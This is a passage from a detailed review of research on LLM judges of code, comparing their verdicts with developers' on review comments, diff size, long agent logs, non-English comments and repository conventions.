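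The Buse dataset is strong evidence that weak preferences aren't the whole explanation. Each of its snippets has 121 ratings, so random differences between raters should largely cancel out in the average. Yet the models did badly on Buse and well on MBJP, which has only two ratings per program. If noisy ratings were the main problem, the results should have been the reverse. The 2011 formula reached 0.75 on Buse, so the ratings contain a pattern that the models' scores don't capture.

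### What the judge couldn't see

Missing context was the most common cause of disagreement in the refactoring study. Mittal and colleagues suggest that it also partly explains why judges undervalue clarity in completions, since clarity can depend on a team's conventions, which the file may not show.

Some pairs in TRACE also had prompts that were too long for some judges, so those judges saw only part of the prompt. Their accuracy was usually much lower on those pairs, but leaving them out hardly changes the overall results. Atla Selene 1's accuracy on completions rises from 46.0% to 47.3%, and Skywork Critic's from 48.6% to 49.4%.

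The human panel provides a better test because its members were also outsiders, who presumably saw roughly what the judges saw and knew no more about the users' teams. Their majority still matched the user in 25 of 30 completion pairs (83%). If that rate holds in a larger sample, the visible code contains enough information to do considerably better than the best judge's 68.1%. For edits, the panel matched the user in only 20 of 30 pairs (67%), so missing context could be limiting both people and judges.

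However, missing context can't explain why judges agreed with people so much more often in the refactoring study than in TRACE. The judges in the refactoring study saw only the two versions of the code, without even a commit message, while the judges of completions and edits in TRACE also saw code from the surrounding file.

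## Can judges tell which review comments developers find useful?

Researchers ask LLM judges two questions about review comments, and the answers are easy to confuse: whether a machine's comment makes the same point as a human reviewer's, and whether a comment is worth acting on. In the timeout example, suppose the human reviewer commented only that the function for the retry count still has the same faulty `or`. A review bot that warns about `None` coming from the loader hasn't matched the reviewer's comment, but it has found the more serious bug. If the bot repeats the reviewer's point instead, it matches, but the developer may leave the retry count alone because the issue was about timeouts.

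Judges seem fairly good at matching comments, but much worse at telling which ones are useful. The SWE-PRBench judge, which compares models' comments with human reviewers' comments, reached a kappa of 0.75, and the code-auditing judge nearly always agreed with the two security researchers. But in a comparison with engineers' decisions on the usefulness of 2,604 comments, every judge did worse than a script that always answered "useful".

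### Turning a reviewer's point into a test

Researchers have often judged whether two comments match by how much their wording overlaps. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can fail. A human reviewer noticed that a new check in the python-telegram-bot repository would crash on the malformed input `[1]`. The review tool Codex raised the same problem in different words. BLEU, a word-overlap measure, gave the pair 0 out of 100, and a measure that compares numerical representations of the texts gave 55.

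An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it treats comments as equivalent too readily. In a change to PostHog, an analytics product, a developer limited a stored list of column names to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a text field with no limit. Claude Code also flagged the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. An LLM judge classified the two comments as raising the same concern, although they proposed different fixes.

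The paper's benchmark, c-CRAB, uses tests instead of a judge. GPT-5.2 first discards human comments that no test could check, such as thanks and requests for clarification. For each remaining comment, it writes a test that must fail on the submitted code and pass on the code after the developer addressed the comment. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, then revises the submitted code using only the human comment as guidance, and the comment stays in the benchmark if the revision passes the test. Of 1,313 comments, 234 remained, from 184 pull requests. To score a review tool, the benchmark has the same agent revise the code using the tool's comments, then runs the tests on the result.

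| Review tool | Comments written | Tests passed | Comments per test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 18 |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% | 23 |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 10 |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 7 |

The four tools together passed 41.5% of the tests. The paper contrasts this with 100% for human reviewers, but only because Zhang and colleagues had dropped every human comment that didn't lead the agent to a passing revision. A second human reviewer who hadn't seen the first one's comments would presumably miss many of the 234 points too. Extra comments also don't lower the pass rate. Codex passed the fewest tests but wrote the fewest comments per test passed.

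Tests avoid the randomness of a judge's verdicts and require a comment to lead to a working fix, but they can be too narrow. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192 inspect the source code, for instance to see whether it contains a `TextField`, so they may fail a good fix that takes another form. Codex passed 38% of the behavioural tests but only 16% of the source-code tests. Two of the researchers compared 50 tests with the original comments and found, among other faults, that some tests covered only part of a comment and some were tied to one implementation.

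Another weakness is that the human comment may be wrong, as in the PostHog example. The reviewer worried that three 60-character names would run out of space. But in the line of code the paper prints, the 200-character limit applies to each name in the list, so they would have fitted. Claude Code described the limit more accurately, but its comment failed the test because the reviewer had asked for a `TextField`.

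Human comments are often poor references in other ways. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCRCEval*, examined 100 comments from each of two widely used datasets and considered only 3% from one and 8% from the other suitable as models for automatic review. Many were questions such as "why do we need this", and about half depended on code outside the snippet the dataset supplied. A tool can therefore fail to match a human comment because the comment has little content to match.

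Zhang and colleagues also checked usefulness by having two annotators with access to the full repository read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests. The annotators labelled 77 (84%) as pointing out a valid issue or suggesting an improvement. So tools that passed at most a third of the tests still produced mostly sensible comments. But the sample is small, and the standard is generous because a busy developer may turn down a valid suggestion.

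### Engineers' decisions at Beko

*Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice* (Karakaya, Torun et al., 2026) compared LLM judges with the decisions of engineers at Beko, a home appliance company. Beko's review bot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, commented on pull requests, and engineers had to give every comment a final status before merging. The study counted the 1,733 comments marked "fixed" (66.6% of the sample) as useful and the 871 marked "wontFix" as not useful. It excluded comments that were still open and those marked "closed", which engineers hadn't implemented for outside reasons.

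Three models judged each comment once in each of four set-ups, made up of two methods, each with two answer formats. G-Eval, in the version used here, puts the criteria into a standard rubric template, while the plain judge uses the same criteria as direct instructions. With each method, the models gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 4. The input included the comment and the pull request's title, description and diff, but no project guidelines or other files. For about 9% of the dataset, the diff was too long for the model, so the researchers cut off the end.

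| | G-Eval, yes/no | G-Eval, 0–4 | Plain judge, yes/no | Plain judge, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 59% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% | 55% |

The paper calls this agreement moderate. Its agreement ratio is not corrected for chance, so a script that labeled every comment "useful" would score 66.6%, higher than all 12 results.

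For every model and both methods, agreement was higher with the 0–4 scale than with yes/no verdicts. Karakaya and colleagues suggest that a graded scale lets the judge express borderline cases. A simpler explanation is that the study counted any score of 1 or more as useful, although its rubric describes a 1 as minor or generic guidance with limited impact. This low cut-off turns more of the judge's scores into "useful" verdicts, and because two-thirds of the comments were "fixed", that raises agreement even if the judge can't tell good comments from bad ones. The table compares raw agreement with chance agreement for G-Eval with the 0–4 scale, the only set-up for which the paper gives more detailed measures. The "wontFix" column and the last column are calculated from those measures.

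| | "Fixed" comments judged useful | "wontFix" comments judged useful | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90% | 94% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 78% | 59% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 68% | 57% | 56% |

GPT-4.1-mini had the highest agreement in the study because it labeled nearly every comment useful, including about 94% of those that engineers declined. The Youden index is within 0.04 of zero for all three models. The paper warns that agreement may overstate the judges' reliability, because the correlation it measured was also close to zero.

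A stricter cut-off might have been more informative. If engineers fixed comments that scored 4 much more often than comments that scored 1, a cut-off of 1 would hide that difference. The share of "fixed" comments at each score would show whether they did, but the paper reports results for only one cut-off.

### Why engineers ignore sound comments

Karakaya and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the labels. A director of software engineering at Beko told them that developers may choose "wontFix" very quickly because their priority is often to get a change into production. A comment can also be technically valid but redundant, because a safeguard elsewhere in the system already handles the problem. Sometimes the team knows about a rare edge case and has decided to accept it. The diff doesn't show any of these reasons. The "fixed" label may also be unreliable, since developers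 under time pressure may resolve comments just to move on.

Such labels can mislead. The paper's introduction cites earlier work at Beko for the claim that 33.4% of the bot's comments can be incorrect, misleading or not applicable, which is exactly the share marked "wontFix" in this dataset. If the figure comes from those labels, it counts some comments as faulty only because an engineer was too busy to address them.

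The director's account is plausible, but it comes from a single interview. Random errors in the labels would also have to be very common to explain results this poor. If one label in five were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still have a Youden index of about 0.47. An index near zero means the judges couldn't recognise useful comments, the labels were almost unrelated to usefulness, or some of both.

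A human baseline could separate these explanations. Other engineers could read the same title, description, diff and comment and predict whether the developer fixed the problem. Good predictions would suggest that the judges are at fault, while results no better than chance would point to the labels or the missing context. The study is good evidence against using these judges to predict what Beko's engineers will do. It is poor evidence that judges can't assess comments in general, because it has no human baseline and covers only one company and one bot.

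### Scoring how well a comment is written

People and models appear to agree much more closely when they score a comment's qualities than when they predict what a developer will do with it. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 and human raters score comments on nine criteria, including readability, relevance, actionability and brevity. They then measured how closely GPT-4's scores and each person's scores followed the human average. GPT-4's intraclass correlations with that average ranged from 0.62 for readability and brevity to 0.83 for how clearly the comment explained the issue, while the human raters' ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. The comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because each person's scores are part of the average. The raters were graduate students, not working developers.

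GPT-4 judged comments for $0.06 each, compared with $0.62 for a person, and ranked six comment generators in almost the same order as the human judges did. The test was easy because five of the generators were older systems that often produced remarks such as "why is this needed", while the sixth was GPT-4 itself, with the evaluation criteria in its prompt. Both the human judges and the GPT-4 judge ranked that sixth generator first every time.

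Other researchers have relied on such scores to build training data. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) explicitly assume that a capable model can reliably replace human evaluators. They cite earlier studies and their own check against 100 hand-graded comments as support. On that basis, they used Llama-3.1-70B to grade 176,613 review comments.

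The follow-up study, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, relies heavily on this assumption. Its pipeline deleted 5,895 comments because Llama had scored their relevance below 4 out of 10. Deleting some of them, such as "This is gross", seems reasonable. The pipeline then selected 77,824 (46%) of the remaining 170,718 comments for rewriting because Llama had classified them as uncivil or scored their clarity or conciseness below 7.

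Another model would probably have chosen a rather different 46%. When MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-nano scored 1,668 of the comments, their rank correlations with Llama were about 0.6 for relevance and 0.5 for clarity, but only 0.33 and 0.34 for conciseness. The paper presents these figures as support for its method. At a correlation of 0.34, two models that each sent the less concise half for rewriting would make the same decision on only about 61% of comments, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement across the whole dataset may be higher, because the researchers drew the 1,668 comments from a highly curated subset, and a narrow range of quality lowers correlations.

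Llama also rewrote the comments and then scored the new versions, so the higher scores may partly reflect a preference for its own style. Ben Sghaier and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the original comments and another on the rewritten ones, which gives more independent evidence. The second model scored 46% higher on BLEU when writing comments and 22% higher on CodeBLEU, a similar measure for code, when revising code. The BLEU gain may come partly from the rewritten comments being more uniform and so easier to predict. The CodeBLEU gain is more convincing because the goal of that task is to produce the right revision.

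Even accurate scores for clarity, relevance and conciseness wouldn't show that a comment is correct. A bot can state a false alarm clearly and briefly, and a developer will still have to spend time disproving it.

### Developer actions as a measure of usefulness

Companies that run review bots can track what developers do after a comment. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) covers a year of use in more than 1,900 repositories at Atlassian. Its measure, "code resolution", counts comments that triggered code changes in later commits. The paper reports that pull requests took 30.8% less time to complete and that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments.

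These changes are substantial, but they don't measure whether the bot's comments were right. Human reviewers would write fewer comments if the bot had already found the problems or if they had begun to read less carefully. Engineers said the bot could detect errors accurately and suggest practical fixes, but sometimes made incorrect or unusable comments when it lacked context.

Atlassian also uses developer actions to train a filter. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of industry case studies, the filter is a small language model trained on more than 50,000 of the bot's comments to predict which ones would lead to a code change. A developer may follow poor advice because it is quicker than arguing, or change the code for another reason, so ZenML goes too far in describing comments that developers act on as valuable by definition. Still, such a filter learns from what a company's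 developers do, whereas the judges at Beko had only a general description of usefulness.

Public data on developer actions is becoming harder to interpret because the "developer" may be a coding agent. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found that 248,641 of 2.8 million agent-written pull requests (8.8%) had received at least one review from an AI tool. If an agent changes the code in response, the change shows that one model accepted another's advice. The paper also cites studies in which developers adopted AI suggestions far less often than human ones. The AI suggestions may have been worse, but developers may also trust a colleague more than a bot, in which case the same comment would count as more useful when a person wrote it.

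### The dispute over Sashiko

Experienced Linux kernel developers have publicly disagreed about a bot's review comments. Gushchin (March 2026) announced the bot in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. Gushchin works for Google, which pays for the computing. By his own measurements, reported in ETN's Finnish news article *Tekoäly tarkistaa nyt Linux-ytimen koodia*, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. He put false alarms below 20%, many of them debatable.

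The first reactions were friendly. The day after the announcement, the maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes told Gushchin he would fix bugs that Sashiko had reported in his own patches. Gushchin promised not to send reviews to public lists without a consensus among the maintainers concerned, and considered reporting only serious bugs.

By early April, developers were arguing over the use of Sashiko in the memory-management subsystem. LWN (2026), a Linux news site, summarised an analysis by Brian Exelbierd that points to one possible source of friction. Sashiko reads the code around a patch as well as the patch, so it can report old bugs that the patch's author didn't create. According to LWN, Exelbierd found that most reviews contained no such reports, but those that did often contained several. One reader asked whether his method undercounted these reports.

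A sharper complaint came in May, when Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that Sashiko had issued a formal statement of review, which he thought only a person could make. He also complained of false positives, misleading comments and "useless noise". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended AI in July, calling it "clearly a useful" tool after a dispute over Sashiko, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*.

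Gushchin's figures and Kozlowski's complaint could both be accurate. A false-alarm rate just under 20% would still produce many wrong comments on mailing lists as busy as the kernel's, and each one takes time to check. A correct report of an old bug, even one worth fixing, can also be a nuisance to a developer who only edited a nearby line. A judge given only the diff and the comment can't assess whether the recipient is the right person to act on it.

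## Does agreement fall when the diff is large or the context is long?

In the timeout example, the judge needed to see the code that loads the settings, so putting more of the repository in the prompt could help. But length can also reduce agreement in three ways. A longer change has more places for an error. A longer prompt can make it harder for the model to use the lines that matter. And when a prompt has a size limit, the software that builds it may leave out code, which the judge then can't assess.

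A judge can reject a patch with three bugs by finding any one of them, so additional bugs can make the right verdict easier to reach. But a long, correct patch gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly objected to one harmless line in every thousand, independently of the others, it would reject 1.7% of correct 17-line patches and 39% of correct 500-line patches. Both sizes are realistic, since the golden patches in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR study of much harder pull requests. Li's judges, which saw only the issue and the patch, also worked on SWE-bench, so their error rates probably also describe mostly short changes.

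Few studies have directly compared LLM judges' accept/reject verdicts with human reviewers' on patches of different lengths. Most of the evidence comes from two related tasks, writing review comments and grading logs of what an agent did.

### More context, lower scores

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether extra context helps models find the problems that human reviewers had raised. Its 350 pull requests, selected from 700 candidates, each have at least two substantive human comments. The median pull request adds 158 lines and changes six files. Eight models reviewed 100 of the pull requests with each of three prompts. Prompt length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

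| Prompt | Contents | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | Title, description, a model-written summary and the diff | 2,000 tokens |
| Diff with file content | The same, plus code from the changed files and related ones | 2,200 tokens |
| Full context | The same, plus outlines of the tests | 2,500 tokens |

With the diff alone, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had flagged, and no model found more than 31% with any prompt. The next table shows that share and the overall benchmark score for five of the models.

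| Model | Issues found, diff only | Score, diff only | Score, with file content | Score, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

All eight models scored lower with the full context than with the diff alone. Both Mistral models improved slightly between the second and third prompts, although Kumar describes the decline as steady. Models gain points for finding the human reviewers' issues and lose points for inventing or repeating issues, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model found fewer of the reviewers' issues.

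Two of the three models with a detailed breakdown dropped most on issues that depend on surrounding code, which the extra context should have made easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on these issues when the prompt included file content. Kumar attributes this to attention dilution, where the model gives the changed lines less weight when other code surrounds them.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that the models saw less of the change. Kumar acknowledges that 500 extra tokens of length can't explain the decline on their own. The prompt builder sets aside at least 400 tokens for code from the changed files, but the second prompt is only about 200 tokens longer than the first, so the diff probably got less space.

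Even the diff-only prompt included at most four changed files, so at least half of the 350 pull requests had files that no model received. Kumar reports no truncation because the prompt builder drops whole files rather than cutting them short. But a model can't find an issue in a missing file, so the 31% partly reflects how Kumar built the prompts.

The benchmark also defines agreement strictly. A model got credit only for issues that a human reviewer had raised, even if its other points were valid. The instructions asked for four to six issues per pull request, which limits the score where people had raised many more. People miss issues too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes. Kumar suggests that a second human reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the first one's issues, but that estimate comes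 from earlier literature, not from measurements on these pull requests.

### Checking the benchmark's judge

An LLM judge decided which of the models' comments matched a human one. It labelled each comment as confirmed (a reviewer had raised the same issue), plausible (correct, but not raised by a reviewer) or fabricated. To validate the judge, Kumar took ten comments with each label and had them labelled again from the written rubric, without showing the judge's verdicts. The two sets of labels matched on 25 of the 30 comments, or 83.3%. Because the judge's labels were split equally, chance agreement is one-third, which gives

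$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.75$$

This is a good result from a very small sample. A 95% interval for the raw agreement is about 66% to 93%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50 to 0.89. The labels are also unlikely to be equally common across all the comments, so overall agreement could be higher or lower.

Kumar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, relabel 127 comments that GPT-4o-mini had written on ten pull requests. The second judge agreed with the main judge, GPT-5.2, on 78.7% of the comments (kappa 0.616). Agreement was 78% for comments written from the diff alone, 73% for those written with file content and 85% for those written with the full context. Each group had only 40 to 46 comments, so these differences could be chance, but they don't suggest that matching comments gets harder as the reviewer model's context grows. Both judges also ranked the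 three prompts in the same order, so the decline in scores probably isn't specific to one judge.

### Judging a long log

An agent's log can be far longer than a diff, because it records the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their output. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* validated its judges by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority label from three annotators on each of 200 agent runs. The checks included whether the agent had read exactly the files it needed, and whether it had completed everything the user asked for (instruction following).

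| Judge | File reading, agreement | File reading, kappa | Instruction following, agreement | Instruction following, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | −0.01 | 70.5% | −0.03 |

Gemini-3-Flash, the best judge overall, also agreed with people on 92.5% of verdicts about damage to the environment and 93.5% of those about wasted resources. The paper describes agreement as strong on these narrower checks and weaker on instruction following, which requires the judge to track all of the agent's actions and work out their combined result. Kappa clearly supports the claim of strong agreement only for Gemini on file reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 85% of the file-reading labels but had a kappa of 0.08.

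These results don't isolate the effect of length, because judging instruction following would require more reasoning even in a short log, while a judge can check file reading by looking for particular events in a list of actions. The researchers did find that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, and they suggest that the judges lost track of the accumulated information. They don't report agreement rates by log length. They also don't report how often the three annotators agreed with one another, so 72% could be close to the human level or well below it.

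*TRAIL* (2025) measured the effect of length more directly. Annotators with software engineering experience marked 841 errors in 148 agent logs from research tasks and repository bug fixes. LLM judges then had to identify the type and location of each error. They did worse on longer logs. Length had a correlation of −0.38 with accuracy in locating errors and −0.30 with the score for naming error types. The first correlation means that length accounts for about 14% of the variation in location accuracy. Some of that may come from the tasks, since harder tasks probably produce longer logs and less obvious errors.

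The bug-fixing logs averaged over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight judges (o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) couldn't process them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, correctly identified both the type and the location of 18% of errors on research tasks and 5% on bug fixing. Yet its overall scores correlated better with people's on bug fixing (0.82) than on research (0.46). The 0.82 is imprecise because only 30 of the bug-fixing logs contained errors. Still, a judge may be able to match people's overall assessment of a long log without finding the errors they found. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long logs better.

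### Small diffs and large ones

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports one of the few breakdowns by diff size. (This is a different Kumar from the one who built SWE-PRBench.) Five models looked for bugs in 150 diffs. The table shows Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Lines in the diff | Number of diffs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.66 |
| 10–50 | 10 | 0.80 |
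| 50–150 | 34 | 0.07 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.04 |

The researchers call diff size the dominant predictor of performance, but their data can't separate size from the kind of bug. They planted bugs in 100 short pieces of code, with diffs of at most 40 lines, and took the other 50 diffs from real bug fixes. As a result, all but two of the diffs under 50 lines had planted bugs, and every longer diff came from a real bug fix. The studies of Python functions and hardware designs suggested that planted bugs are easier to catch at any length.

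The labels for the real diffs are also doubtful. A script, rather than a person, assigned them by marking every block of code that the fix had removed or changed as the location of a bug, so a long fix that included some tidying would seem to contain many bugs. Unless the researchers reversed the diffs, a model that correctly saw nothing wrong with a fix would also count as having missed the bug.

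Another test in the same paper suggests that the labels explain much of the drop in F1. Kumar and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 real pull requests from a different benchmark, where people had selected the 136 issues to find. Its F1 was 0.36 there, compared with 0.07 on their own real diffs. Only the last two rows of the table compare real diffs by size. F1 falls from 0.07 to 0.04 between them, but the last row has just 14 diffs.

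Cutting code from a prompt seems to reduce agreement, but the effect on average agreement depends on how often code is cut. Some prompts in TRACE and at Beko were too long for the judges, but that explains little of their overall disagreement with developers.

### How people do on large changes

Human reviewers also do worse on large changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* cites two earlier studies that found review less effective on larger changes. It also cites Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large. Larger changes may also require more work from reviewers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes a study of two open-source projects. In one of them, changes that touched more files and more code led to more revisions during review.

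Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, measured how reviewers spread their comments across the files in 330,343 multi-file pull requests. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds are about half as high in a ten-file pull request as in a two-file one. A file may have received no comments because it was correct, rather than because reviewers neglected it. In this dataset, files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later.

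File position affects human reviewers as well as models. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. In their own data, 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. This small difference may partly reflect which files come late in alphabetical order. The risk was lowest for pull requests with around ten files. It was higher for very large ones and also for very small ones, which may give reviewers too little context.

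These studies can't show whether people or judges get worse faster as changes grow, because they measure different things on different code. To compare the two directly, researchers could put the same bug in changes of, for example, 20, 200 and 1,000 lines, and give each version to both experienced reviewers and a judge whose context window fits the whole diff.

The decline in human performance also makes agreement harder to interpret. Suppose a judge rejects 60% of buggy patches whatever their size, while people reject 80% of the small ones and 50% of the large ones. If their mistakes are independent, the judge and the people agree on 56% of the small buggy patches and 50% of the large ones. Agreement falls even though the judge is no worse on large patches and catches more bugs there than the people do. Merge decisions and ordinary review comments are therefore weakest as a reference on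 large changes, where a judge's extra objections are more likely to include bugs that the reviewers missed.

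## Does agreement fall in unfamiliar languages and under a repository's own conventions?

A reviewer may have knowledge that a judge lacks even with the whole diff in its prompt, such as long experience with a rare programming language, fluency in the language of the code's comments, or a memory of why the project stopped using a certain library. Agreement on comments varies with the language they are written in, and it was very low in Chinese. The results for programming languages are too few and too varied to show a general decline. Many rejections result from a repository's conventions, and a judge can't predict them from the code. Supplying the conventions seems to help a little, but the experiments mostly tested models that write code or review comments, not judges.

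### Less common programming languages

Most evidence on LLM judges comes from Java and Python. Crupi and colleagues tested only those two, and the refactoring study used only Java. METR's and Li's patches both come from SWE-bench Verified, which contains only Python projects.

Familiarity with a language doesn't explain why judges do better in some common languages than in others, though they might do worse in languages with less public code to learn from. GPT-4-turbo matched test results better in Java than in Python, and Ouédraogo and colleagues found agreement on readability about as low for Python as for CUDA, which is far less common. The researchers used different code for each language, so differences in the code may explain some of these gaps.

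COBOL, a business language from 1959 that many banks still use, is a harder test. For *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 COBOL programs with deliberate errors, and experts confirmed the errors. Four judges from IBM's code-checking pipeline found about 45% to 63% of the issues. They often overlooked missing code, such as a check that a file operation had succeeded.

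These percentages are rough because the researchers didn't know how many errors each program contained. They estimated the number by combining the issues that the judge and a pattern-matching checker reported. Suppose each reports ten issues, two of which are on both lists. The estimated total is 18, so the judge's detection rate is 10/18, or 56%. If five of the issues that only the judge reported were false alarms, the rate should be 5/13, or 38%, and any errors that both missed would lower it further. On the other hand, experts built the checker around errors that earlier judges had overlooked, which may make the estimated rate too low.

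When the researchers put the checker's findings in the prompt, the best judge covered 74% of the issues. But it reported only 67% of the issues it had found without them, so the hints may have led it to miss other errors. The study covers no other language, so it can't show whether the same judges would catch similar errors in Java.

Teams can also adjust a judge to a particular language task. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a judge that scores translated programs on a seven-point scale. Experts scored some of the translations and explained their scores, and the researchers revised the prompt to bring the judge's scores closer to the experts'. Agreement on the translations used for tuning would probably overstate agreement on new ones.

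Verilog is also much rarer than Python, but most of Mahmud's judges erred mainly by rejecting correct hardware designs. Weak knowledge of a language may therefore make a judge either too harsh or too lenient. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely rejected correct designs or accepted incorrect ones, so a less common language isn't necessarily a problem for newer models.

A fair comparison would test the same kinds of bug in each language. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for models that review pull requests, could support part of this because it has 500 examples in each of five programming languages. However, only 50 examples per language are free of bugs, so each false rejection would add two percentage points to a language's false rejection rate, and a model that objected to every example would be right 90% of the time.

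### Comments that aren't in English

Code in a common programming language can contain names and comments in Greek or Chinese, especially in companies' private repositories. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, tested how well judges assess such comments. They collected 500 files from GitHub in each of five languages, removed a comment from each file and had five small code models write a replacement.

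Native speakers with programming experience labelled all 12,500 replacements. A correct comment had to contain all the information in the original. A partially correct one had a small error, such as a spelling mistake or a wrong variable name, and the rest were incorrect. The table combines the results for the five models.

| Language | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 28% | 8% |
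| Dutch | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Polish | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Greek | 28% | 26% | 45% |
| Chinese | 12% | 41% | 48% |

Eight judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three models from Chinese developers, then labelled the same comments. The prompts were in the language of the comments and included the code, the original comment and a list of 26 error types. With most prompts, the best judges reached a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.6 to 0.8, but in Chinese every judge stayed just below 0.3. Agreement was also lower in English than in Dutch, Polish and Greek, which surprised the researchers.

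The mix of correct, partially correct and incorrect comments could account for much of the English result. Suppose a judge labels 80% of correct comments as correct, 15% as partially correct and 5% as incorrect, with the reverse pattern for incorrect comments. It labels half of the partially correct comments properly and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels. With the mixes in the table, its weighted kappa would be 0.61 in English and 0.73 in Greek, although its error rates are the same in both. In Chinese it would be 0.63, so the mix can't explain the kappas below 0.3.

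Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited number of experts labelled each language. If the experts who labelled the Chinese comments were strict, that could have lowered both the judges' agreement with them and the share of comments that counted as correct. The judges may also have been worse at assessing Chinese comments. Labels from more native speakers would help separate the two explanations.

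When a judge called a comment correct, the experts usually agreed, except in Chinese. When it called one incorrect, they often considered the comment at least partially correct. The judges were generally too harsh in English. In the other languages, they were more likely to approve a comment that the native speaker had rejected, which would make code models look better outside English than they are.

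The judges also had trouble identifying what was wrong with a comment. They missed most cases in which the model kept writing after the comment should have ended, a fault the experts recorded 2,324 times. They reported missing detail much more often than the experts did, and most of the grammar and vocabulary errors they reported didn't match the experts' labels. The mismatch on language errors matters most in Greek, where the experts found 979 such errors, compared with 66 in English. Agreement was also weak on plausible but false statements that the model had guessed from the code. The judges did best on faults that are easy to see, such as runnable code or a web address in the comment.

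Some judges didn't return a usable answer. When prompted for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 VL 235B returned empty answers more than 60% of the time in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch. It didn't have this problem with the other prompts, so a team that adds a new language may have to retest its prompts.

LLMs that judge ordinary text are also inconsistent across languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 between models' results in different languages. Neither that figure nor the comment study shows whether Greek variable names would make a judge worse at finding bugs.

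### A correct patch that breaks a local rule

A convention is a rule or habit that a project's developers expect every change to follow. Conventions cover things like naming, error handling, which outside libraries the code may use, how much one pull request should change, and how to submit it. A diff rarely includes these conventions. Some are in a contributor guide, others appear only in old review comments or in the way existing files are written, and some are known only to the maintainers.

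Suppose a program downloads exchange rates, and a user reports that it crashes whenever the server is briefly unavailable. A coding agent submits this patch:

```diff
+import time
+
 def fetch_rates(client):
-    return client.get("/rates")
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return client.get("/rates")
+        except ConnectionError:
+            if attempt == 2:
+                raise
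+            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

The new code tries three times, waits one second after the first failure and two after the second, and passes on the error if the third attempt fails. It fixes the problem, and a test with a server that fails twice and then recovers will pass.

But this project forbids calls to `time.sleep`. Developers use the project's own `clock.sleep` instead, which the tests replace with a version that returns at once. With the patch, the new test takes three seconds, and a few hundred tests like it would add many minutes to every run. The maintainer asks for a one-word change, from `time` to `clock`, and a matching import.

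A judge given only the issue and the diff has no grounds to reject the patch, and accepting it would be correct in most repositories. Extra context could help, but some kinds are much clearer than others.

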